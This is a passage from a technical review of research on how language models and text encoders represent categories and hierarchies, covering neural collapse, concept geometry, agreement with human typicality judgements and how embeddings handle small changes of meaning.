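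In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) ask how categories arise from these overlaps. They take the table that records which tokens follow which contexts, centre it, and use singular value decomposition to break it into independent patterns ranked by strength. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. In ordinary text, single patterns usually did not match human categories, but combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, names and months.

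Stronger patterns are also learned earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, for a squared version of the loss, a pattern appears at a time inversely proportional to its strength. A two-layer transformer trained with the usual loss distinguished plants from animals by epoch 20, and learned narrower groups, such as animals that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

These results depend on different contexts sharing next tokens. If every context had exactly one next token and all tokens were equally common, all the patterns would be equally strong and the table would contain no categories. Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider that case irrelevant to language models because short contexts recur with many different continuations.

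### Artificial languages with one answer for each context

*Structure Before Collapse*, a later paper by Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), points out that a context of hundreds of words almost never occurs twice, so the training data contain only one continuation for it. If most training examples are like this, shared next words cannot explain how models learn categories from them.

They trained transformers on three artificial languages in which each input has one fixed answer. The simplest has two colours and four shapes, which give eight labels such as "red circle". Each of its 800 inputs has three tokens: a unique number, a shade such as dark red, and a variant of a shape such as small circle. No token stands for "red" in general, and the labels don't indicate that a red circle is related to a red square.

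To track what the networks learned, they calculated the similarity between the last-layer hidden states of every pair of inputs. They then correlated this table of similarities with two ideal tables, one that counts the attributes each pair shares and one that records only whether the pair's labels match.

| Input compared with a red circle | Shared attributes | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Another red circle | 2 | 1 |
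| Red square | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, around epoch 30 in the largest network, the similarities followed the shared attributes. The correlation between them came close to 1 in some networks. That correlation then fell, while the correlation with the label table kept rising. By epoch 10,000, the inputs had moved toward eight equally separated groups. The largest networks showed both phases most clearly, so the early grouping was not due to the networks being too small.

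The correlations can mislead because the two ideal tables are similar. With eight equal labels, the correlation between the tables is 0.71, so a network that encoded no information about colour or shape beyond the labels would still score 0.71 on shared attributes. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. Early in training, pairs that shared an attribute were again closer than pairs that shared none, but this difference later shrank.

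A simplified model suggests why. It adds up one vector for each feature of the input, scales the sum to length one and compares it with eight fixed label vectors arranged as a simplex. All red inputs share the vector for red, so moving one during training also moves the others. With 100 inputs per label, the first training step moves a red circle toward its own label with weight 201 and toward each of the four labels that share its colour or shape with weight 100. Labels that share neither have weight zero.

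Later, the unique numbers let the model adjust each input separately. A second theorem shows that if training reaches the lowest loss, all inputs with the same label share one point, and the points for the different labels form a simplex. Without the scaling to length one, the simplified model keeps its grouping by attributes until training ends.

The rise and fall resembles the CIFAR-100 run in which a network trained on broad labels learned the differences between subclasses and then lost them. Here the labels are narrow, and the network loses the relations between them. It can still tell a red circle from a red square, but it no longer places them closer together than a red circle and a blue square.

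The other two languages are closer to real ones, and the networks trained on them collapsed less completely. In one, the classes of the subject and the verb determine the class of the object, and some classes are much more common than others. In the other, the answer depends on a word's position in a grammatical tree. Grouping by category was still faintly visible at epoch 10,000 in the tree language, especially in narrow networks. The label pattern was generally strongest in the last layers. In the colour language, the earlier layers could keep the grouping by attributes.

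### Where the variance lies in real models

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia text. Abrahao collected hidden states from the layer before the last and grouped them by the token that came next. A clustering algorithm then sorted the averages of about 500 common tokens into ten categories. This allows an exact split of the total variance:

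$$\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c\lVert\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k\lVert m_k-\mu\rVert^2$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of contexts followed by token $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are their mean and variance. Category $k$ contains $N_k$ contexts, the token's category has mean $m_{k(c)}$, and the overall mean is $\mu$. The first sum is the variance among contexts with the same next token, the second is the variance between tokens of one category, and the third is the variance between categories.

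Suppose hidden states had a single coordinate. Two contexts before "spaniel" are at 5 and −1, and two before "terrier" are at 3 and −3. Two before "Monday" are also at 3 and −3, and two before "Tuesday" are at 1 and −5. The token averages are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the category averages are 1 for dogs and −1 for days. The total variance is 11, of which 9 is between contexts of the same token, 1 between tokens of the same category and 1 between categories. These shares, 82%, 9% and 9%, are almost exactly those of the smallest Pythia model.

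| Model | Same next token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

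In every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category averages lie almost on one line, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token, so these models are far from full collapse. Another 4% to 13% was between tokens in the same category, and 4% to 12% was between categories. These shares changed little when Abrahao included about 25,000 tokens instead of 500.

Categories can be easy to tell apart even when they account for a small share of the variation. Most of the variation may be in directions that do not affect the category, as in the image networks that Luthra and colleagues studied.

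The split also shows that the tokens are not equally separated. If 500 equally common tokens formed a simplex and were divided into ten equal categories, 9/499 of the variance among token averages, or 1.8%, would lie between categories. In the models in the table other than GPT-2 XL, about half of the variance does. Part of that comes from the clustering algorithm, which finds groups in any uneven cloud of points. Abrahao generated random points with the same overall shape as the token averages, and clustering separated them at least 57% as well as the real ones.

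The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, although Wu and Papyan found that within-token variance fell as models grew. Their measure may explain part of the disagreement, because it divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between token averages. Doubling the length of every vector cuts the result to a quarter without changing the vectors' arrangement. Abrahao's earlier draft used the same measure and reported a 145-fold improvement with size, but the trend was flat or slightly reversed under the standard measure. Wu and Papyan found that token averages grow longer in wider models, so their trend may partly reflect vector length.

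### Centring and the average cosine

Abrahao also withdrew a claim from an earlier draft that the categories form a simplex, in which every pair of the $K$ category averages has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. The average cosine across pairs in that draft was about −0.10 for ten categories, close to the ideal −0.111, but almost any arrangement gives an average close to that value.

Centring subtracts the overall mean, so the $K$ vectors add up to zero. Their squared lengths and the dot products between different vectors, counting each pair twice, therefore also add up to zero. If the vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine must be exactly $-1/(K-1)$. For example, four vectors of equal length at 0, 10, 180 and 190 degrees have an average cosine of −1/3, the same as a regular tetrahedron, although two pairs nearly coincide. Random groupings of the tokens came at least as close to the ideal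 as the learned categories did. Evidence for a simplex has to come from how little the cosines vary between pairs.

Abrahao's theory predicts an irregular arrangement instead. Weight decay acts on every token's output vector, so it penalises a category's average output vector more when the category contains more tokens. For two categories, under simplifying assumptions, the lengths of these averages are inversely proportional to the number of tokens in each category. In four trained models, the category with more tokens had the shorter average output vector in all 24 comparisons, though the effect was weaker than the formula implies.

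### A lower limit on spread

Wu and Papyan treat within-token variance as something that shrinks with better training. Abrahao argues that much of this variance stores contextual information the model needs, and proves a lower limit on spread for a category with two tokens, such as "spaniel" and "terrier".

Let $q$ be the probability of "spaniel" given that the next word is one of the two, and let $\bar q$ be its average over contexts. Let $I$ be the average information that a context gives about which of the two comes next, and let $R$ be an upper limit on the length of the difference between their output vectors. The average squared distance $D$ of the hidden states from their mean then satisfies

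$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

The proof has three steps. If contexts are informative, the variance of $q$ is at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$. The probability $q$ is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores, and the slope of that function is at most 1/4, so the score difference has at least 16 times the variance of $q$. Finally, the score difference is the inner product of the hidden state with a vector of length at most $R$, so its variance is at most $R^2D$.

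Suppose the two breeds are equally common overall, and "spaniel" is 90% likely in half the contexts and 10% likely in the rest. Then $I$ is 0.37 and $D$ must be at least $1.47/R^2$. If all the hidden states were the same, the model could only give each breed a probability of one half.

The theorem rules out complete collapse of a category whose tokens depend on context, but it explains less of the measurements than the paper's title suggests. It would still hold if all the "spaniel" contexts shared one point and all the "terrier" contexts another, so it does not account for the large variance among contexts with the same next token. Ambiguity explains that variance more directly, because two contexts that both precede "spaniel" can still require different hidden states if they differ in which other words are likely. The theorem's limit also falls as $R$ grows, so longer output vectors allow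 a smaller spread.

The tests agree with this narrower reading. The variance between a category's token averages correlated positively with $I$ in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, while the total variance within a category showed no consistent relation to $I$. The information estimated from one model also predicted the spread in another, so the correlation was not just the result of measuring one model's geometry twice. For categories with more than two tokens, the lower limit is still a conjecture.

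### Category structure during training

The developers of Pythia and OLMo-2 published copies of their models from many stages of training, so Abrahao could track the three shares over time. In Pythia, the share between categories stayed near 3% for the first 16 steps and rose sharply between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six sizes measured, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The 6.9-billion-parameter model recovered only slightly and the 1-billion-parameter model kept falling, which Abrahao cannot explain.

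Before looking at the later OLMo-2 copies, Abrahao set four criteria for judging whether this pattern repeated. The one-billion-parameter model met three and narrowly missed the fourth, which used a different measure of collapse.

| Training text read by OLMo-2 | Share between categories |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 1 billion tokens | 20.1% |
| 21 billion tokens | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion tokens | 12.4% |
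| 4 trillion tokens | 10.8% |

The categories came from the final copy of each model and fit that copy best, which could make the late recovery look larger than it was. Parts of speech, which do not depend on the model, showed the same pattern in OLMo-2, peaking at 12.8%, falling to 5.0% and recovering to 8.4%. Predictions kept improving throughout, even while the share fell. The fall does not show that the model lost its categories, because the share falls whenever other variance grows faster.

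### Why artificial and real languages end differently

In both kinds of language, broad groups appear early and then weaken. They nearly vanish in the colour language but partly return in most of the models trained on real text. According to Abrahao, this is because information about categories continues to help models predict real text. With ten categories, choosing the right category accounts for roughly 40% of a model's remaining loss, and choosing the token within it accounts for the other 60%.

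That can't be the whole explanation, because a network that identifies a red circle also has to detect that it is red. In the colour language, however, each input has one certain answer, and placing related labels close together has no benefit. In real text, many contexts allow several related words, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis show how these shared continuations pull contexts together. Real models also have too many tokens to place them all equally far apart, and they train on most of their text only once or a few times. The networks trained on the artificial languages had 800 to 10,000 inputs and saw each one 10,000 times. Collapse was less complete in the two more realistic artificial languages, which suggests that such conditions matter, but nobody has yet changed them one at a time.

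The measurements also differ. *Structure Before Collapse* reports correlations at the last layer, where collapse was strongest, while Abrahao reports shares of variance one layer earlier. Even if the eight colour-shape labels were all equally separated, forming a perfect simplex, one seventh of the variance would still lie between red and blue.

Abrahao's results do not cover larger models, models trained further to follow instructions, or text in languages other than English. They also give little evidence about whether models distinguish subcategories such as spaniels and terriers. The categories are groups of next tokens, which partly follow grammar, so a context that describes a spaniel counts as a verb context if the next word is "barked". Whatever the model knows about the breed at that point is part of the 79% to 91%, and the split does not separate it from everything else in the context.

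## Comparisons of language-model categories with taxonomies and human judgements

Researchers test whether a language model distinguishes between kinds of animal by comparing its vectors with categories that people drew up independently. Many use WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, with "robin" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". Others use psychologists' records of which things people count as birds and how good an example they consider each one.

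### Categories as vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) require that adding a vector for "animal" to a last-layer hidden state make animal words more likely to come next, without changing the odds of a bird word against a mammal word. Each token's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's output vector, so every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a higher one than "cat", adding the vector would also favour "dog" over "cat". With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues then choose the vector's length so that its dot product with each animal word equals its squared length.

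Suppose the only animals are birds and mammals. All bird words have the output vector (2, 2, 0), all mammal words (2, −2, 0) and all plant words (0, 0, 2). The animal vector is then (2, 0, 0), because its dot product is 4 with every animal word and 0 with every plant word. The bird vector is (2, 2, 0), because its dot product is 8 with every bird word and 0 with every other word. The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector.

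Park and colleagues prove that if each category has a vector that responds to it alone, the step from a category to one of its subcategories is orthogonal to the category's own vector, and so is the difference between two of its subcategories. A set of alternatives such as bird, mammal and fish forms a triangle, with one corner for each. If birds and mammals had merged into one point, no vector could respond to birds alone.

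Angles depend on the coordinate system, so Park and colleagues first whiten the output vectors. They subtract the mean and rescale the axes so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. A compensating change to the hidden states keeps the model's predictions the same.

The researchers tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. For each noun category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words, then took the dot products of that vector with the output vectors of the held-out words and of random words. The theory predicts that these products, divided by the squared length of the category vector, will be 1 for members and 0 for other words. The averages were near 1 for the held-out members and near 0 for random words. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members also averaged close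 to 0.

A second test added the vector from one broad category to another to the hidden state and measured how the difference between two words' scores changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change over pairs of words.

| Step added | Change for words in the broad categories | Narrower contrast | Change for words in the narrower categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
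| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but individual words fit it less closely. A change of 1.22 in a score gap multiplies the odds between two words by 3.4, so adding the plant-to-animal step does favour some mammals over some reptiles. The change equals the dot product of the added step with the difference between two output vectors, whatever the text or hidden state, so the test is a second measurement of the output vectors.

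### Right angles that arise by default

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 0.02. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that this and the whitening explain the right angles Park and colleagues report. If the space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. The theorem's right angles would then appear in any hierarchy, even an invented one.

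Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on new categories. Words for joy had almost no projection on the sadness vector, although one would expect a negative projection for opposites. Nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", produced the same right angles and cornered shapes as the animals, as did an untrained matrix of random output vectors.

Shared words also produce right angles. If a category's vector is the average of its words, the differences between the words and that average add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the average, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues noticed that their shuffled vectors still formed right angles, and suspected that this was because a subcategory's words all belong to its parent too. When they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, which breaks the overlap, the real vectors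 stayed at right angles, while the cosine for the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2.

Another of their controls, which replaced the true parent with a random category, is less convincing. They found a cosine far from zero and concluded that high dimension alone could not explain the right angles. But subtracting an unrelated vector is enough to produce such a cosine. If the vectors for "bird" and "furniture" are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between their difference and "furniture" is −0.71.

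The right angles are therefore weak evidence that Gemma-2B represents a hierarchy. The held-out words are stronger evidence, because a vector fitted to the words for some birds also picked out the words for others. Park and colleagues also found that neighbouring categories, such as "bird" and "mammal", had similar vectors, and this similarity too disappeared after shuffling.

In the small example above, however, the bird and mammal vectors are orthogonal. With whitened vectors, the dot product of two category vectors equals the covariance of their responses across the vocabulary. If two categories share no words and each vector responds only to its own category's words, this covariance is slightly negative. Since neighbouring categories have similar vectors, those vectors must respond to some of the same words, so the theory holds only approximately.

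### Splits from broad to narrow

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the approximate pattern without assuming anything about what the vectors are for. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur within the same short stretch. Their measure of association is

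$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}$$

which is zero when two words occur together only as often as chance predicts. The strongest eigenvectors of this table give the embeddings of word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from its neighbours in text.

On average, the association $M$ between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. For a tree of seven words, with "organism" above "plant" and "animal", "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal", the fitted curve is $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$ at distance $d$. This gives associations of 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01 for words one, two, three and four steps apart.

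Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular two-way tree, if the association depends only on distance and decreases with it, the main principal components separate the words from broad to narrow. Principal components are the independent directions along which the vectors vary, ranked by strength. The fitted formula gives these strengths for the organism tree:

| Component | What it separates | Strength |
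|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing, since all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Second | Plants from animals | 2.71 |
| Third and fourth | Flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |

The strength of the split between bird and fish is a word's association with itself minus its association with the other word, or 1.97 − 0.17. The split between plants and animals is stronger because each side has three words that are associated with one another.

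This order affects which distinctions remain in an embedding with few dimensions. Such an embedding keeps the strongest components, so it loses the difference between bird and fish before the difference between plant and animal. An embedding with more dimensions keeps both, but the difference between bird and fish accounts for less of the variation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found a similar order in tables of next tokens.

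For a wider test, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. They measured how far the $k$ strongest components of the real vectors, $U_k$, span the same directions as the $k$ predicted ones, $V_k$:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about $k/15$ for random directions. Both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B matched the prediction better than they did after shuffling. This held for organisms, for words about cognition and across the other starting words.

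They also repeated Park and colleagues' angle test on vectors generated from the fitted formula alone. Even without noise, the steps from parent to child were nearly but not exactly perpendicular to the parent. Near-orthogonality therefore doesn't require a model to have learned separate controls for broad and narrow categories.

The proof covers word2vec but not transformer training, so the match in Gemma still needs an explanation. The tests also exclude words with several meanings in the chosen set and words that Gemma splits into several tokens.

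*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes a category by its attributes instead of a list of words. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold. A bird passes the thresholds for feathers and laying eggs, and an eagle also passes the one for hunting, so eagles occupy a smaller region inside the region for birds. Xiong reports support from five parts of WordNet. However, GPT-4o generated the attributes and decided which objects have them, so the test partly compares one language model with another.

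### Hierarchies with longer names

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to earlier layers and to names that take more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". They used four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

Given the text "Tokyo is part of", their method takes the hidden state at "Tokyo" in one layer and the state for "Japan" in a later one. It approximates the model's computation between the two with a linear map, averaged over many examples, and then inverts the map to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the hidden states of places. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For example, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for fitting, and Asia and Africa for testing.

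The first measure is how often a hidden state has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. For the second, the researchers subtract that direction from the hidden state at every layer and add another parent's direction. The intervention succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one.

| Model | Measure | Places | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
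|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Correct parent | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Successful intervention | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Correct parent | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Successful intervention | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

These models keep many narrow categories distinct, such as baseball players and football players among athletes. Shuffling the parent labels reduced accuracy to below 2%, so the directions did more than separate narrow names from broad ones. But Sakata and colleagues kept only the relations that a model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. The scores therefore measure how models encode the distinctions they can make, but not how many they miss.

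Even then, the categories assigned at different levels could be inconsistent. The method classified a dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish, and placed the Chinese town of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia.

In the larger Qwen model, the method identified 80% of the parents of organisms, but its interventions succeeded only 12% of the time, which suggests that a readable distinction may be hard to control. The model may use other directions to make its predictions, or the method may have found the right ones only approximately.

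A further experiment changed only the direct parent and then tested the broader categories. In one case, moving Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also moved it from Western Asia to Northern Africa and from Asia to Africa. The table gives the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B. "Changed" means the new label overtook the old one, and "kept" means the shared label stayed on top.

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
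|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
| On another continent | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

The country was the hardest label to change, although the edit targeted it. Sakata and colleagues scored each level separately, so the last row does not mean that all three labels changed together in 30% of cases.

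### Agreement with human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people, using data digitised from three classic psychology studies. Eleanor Rosch's 1973 study covers 48 items in eight categories, her 1975 study covers 552 items in ten, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 study covers 449 items in 18. The studies record typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge each item to be. For example, an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

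The comparison covers more than 40 models. Most are next-token models with up to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The others include BERT, which processes text in both directions; CLIP's text encoders, which were trained contrastively to match captions with images; and the older word2vec and GloVe. The method requires access to embeddings, which excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

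Shani and colleagues took each item's vector from the input layer, where it doesn't depend on context. They also placed each item in the prompt "This is a [item]" and took its vector from every later layer. They grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of compact groups, using the same number of groups as the human data. They scored the match between the two groupings with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups.

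All the models beat chance. The average score was about 0.55 at each model's best layer and about 0.45 at the input layer, but the input-layer figure is doubtful because the paper's list of scores by model and dataset contains none above 0.29 for that layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size.

The broad groups formed early. In OLMo-7B, a model with published training checkpoints, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then rose more slowly, with no late fall like the one in the CIFAR-100 run.

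Agreement on typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of each item to its category and correlated it with the human ratings. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the model ranked items in the same order as people and 0 would mean no relation between the rankings. The best layer is the one whose groups matched the human categories most closely.

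| Model | Layer | 1973 | 1975 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Only one | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | Input | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | Best | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | Input | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large | Best | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Input | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Best | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
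| Llama 3, 70 billion | Input | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Best | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Most next-token models scored below 0.2. The 1973 column is the least reliable because it has only 48 items, so even Gemma's 0.28 is not statistically significant. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss fine distinctions inside them.

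### Compression and preserved meaning

They attribute this to a preference for compression over meaning, and measure the trade-off with

$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert z_i-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of items and group $c$ has $n_c$ items with mean $\mu_c$. The first two terms give the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, so many small groups cost more than a few large ones. The last term, which Shani and colleagues call distortion, is the average within-group variance. They set β to 1. The models' k-means groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups they tried. They read this as more efficient compression by the models, and suggest that people accept less efficient categories because these are more flexible.

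This comparison favours the models. For a given number of groups, k-means searches for the grouping with the least distortion in a model's embeddings. The human categories were not chosen to fit those embeddings, but their distortion has to be measured using them because the human studies supply no coordinates.

Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 4, the trout at 5 and the salmon at 6. The human categories, birds and fish, score 1 bit plus a distortion of 2.13, or 3.13 in total. K-means puts the robin alone and the penguin with the fish, which scores 0.81 bits plus a distortion of 0.5, or 1.31 in total. The lower score shows only that k-means fitted the model's distances, as it would for any set of points.

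Like Wu and Papyan's measure, $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the length of the vectors, which affects the distortion but not the number of bits. Among 13 models trained to follow instructions, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between $\mathcal{L}$ and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

### Why low typicality scores do not imply merged categories

A model can clearly separate two birds without ranking them by typicality as people do. Suppose "bird" has the vector (1, 0), "robin" (0.6, 0.8) and "penguin" (0.6, −0.8). The vectors for "robin" and "penguin" are 106 degrees apart, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to "bird", so these similarities don't reflect people's judgement that a robin is the more typical bird.

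The correlation also depends on the layer. BERT's correlation on the 1973 data is 0.38 at the input layer and −0.12 at the layer that best matches the broad categories. Shani and colleagues report typicality for only these two layers, and the second may not be where typicality is clearest.

At the input layer, the vectors for many items are averages over word pieces. Llama's tokenizer splits the average item into 2.2 pieces, and a single piece may carry little information about the animal that the whole word names. Splitting can't fully explain the differences in agreement with people, because Gemma and BERT both average 1.65 pieces per item and Gemma still agrees less with people than BERT does. Shani and colleagues also found no link between tokenisation and their results.

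The later layers do use context, but "This is a robin" contains nothing about how typical a bird a robin is. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how hidden states for about 1,000 words moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, a word's category or sensory properties. Each word's hidden state moved in its own direction, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation. A different prompt could therefore change which items are closest to "bird". Shani and colleagues tried eight prompts on eight models and found that their grouping scores were fairly stable, but typicality depends on smaller differences than grouping does.

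Cosine similarity can also miss a distinction that a linear probe can detect, as with the dogs' breed and pose in the first section. The hierarchy experiments show a similar gap in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing hidden states with each parent's average state identified the correct parent 40% of the time, while Sakata and colleagues' learned directions identified it 75% of the time.

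## Tests of text-embedding models on small changes of meaning

Most of the models in the last two sections learned only to predict words. For document search, engineers usually train such a model further with a contrastive loss. This produces a text encoder, which turns a whole sentence or passage into one embedding. Chatbots that look up documents before answering often depend on these encoders, and may fetch the wrong document if a small change of meaning barely changes the embedding.

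### From language model to text encoder

A text encoder averages a language model's hidden states over all the tokens, or takes the state at one fixed position, and scales the result to length one. Engineers train the encoder on pairs of related texts, such as questions and the passages that answer them, usually with the InfoNCE loss. A question's own passage is its positive, and the passages for the other questions in the batch are its negatives.

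Gao, Yao and Chen introduced an influential version of this training, SimCSE, in 2021. Its unsupervised form makes each positive pair from a single sentence. It passes the sentence through the network twice, with dropout switching off different parts each time, which produces two slightly different embeddings. The supervised form uses a dataset in which people wrote one sentence that follows from a given sentence and another that contradicts it. The sentence that follows is the positive, and the contradiction is a hard negative, a text chosen because it resembles the anchor but should not match it.

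Current encoders use the same methods with larger models and more data. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, released in 2025, starts from a language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on text pairs written by another Qwen model and then on labelled data, with batch negatives and hard negatives. Their loss skips a negative that is clearly more similar to the question than the positive is, because it may be an unlabelled correct answer.

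### Why random negatives teach topic

Suppose the anchor is the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Its similarity is 0.8 to a paraphrase, 0.9 to the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold", and 0.1 to each of 63 unrelated texts. The table gives each text's share of the InfoNCE denominator at τ = 0.1.

| Text compared with the anchor | Random negatives only | With the hard negative |
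|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 94.6% | 26.5% |
| 63 unrelated texts together | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Reversed instruction | Not in the batch | 72.0% |

With only random negatives, the loss is already close to zero (0.06), even though the reversed instruction is closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is. Adding the reversed instruction as a negative raises the loss to 1.33, and nearly all the repulsion from the anchor then acts on that instruction. A random batch rarely contains two texts that differ by one word, so topic alone is enough to identify the positive, which is a form of feature suppression.

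The supervised loss in the image experiments rewarded merging spaniels with terriers. Random negatives do not reward merging the two instructions, but they provide little training signal for separating them. The positives can have the same weakness. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) points out that common training sets take their queries from people's searches and clicks, and that these queries often cover a passage's main topic but not its details.

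### Tests that change one element

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) builds a test by converting sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, editing one part of each graph, and generating a new sentence from the result. An encoder passes if it places the original sentence closer to a true paraphrase than to the edited sentence. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to more than 275 languages by having the encoder match a translation with the original English sentence instead of the edited one.

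The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing gives 50%. The first column of results averages 29 encoders on English. The others average over 200 languages, including many with little training text.

| Edit | Example | *Sentence Smith* | Multilingual E5 | LaBSE | Qwen3, 8 billion | EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | believes → doesn't believe | 70.8 | 94.5 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 87.1 |
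| Role swap | snake bites tiger → tiger bites snake | 79.2 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| Antonym | good → bad | 69.0 | 90.4 | 88.4 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Broader term | penguin → bird | 91.3 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 83.3 | 77.5 |

Within the Qwen family, the average score across the three datasets in the multilingual test rose from 69% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. However, LaBSE, a much smaller encoder trained with hard negatives to match translations, averaged 88%. Every kind of encoder did worse on longer texts. On one dataset, scores fell by 16% from sentences to paragraphs, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

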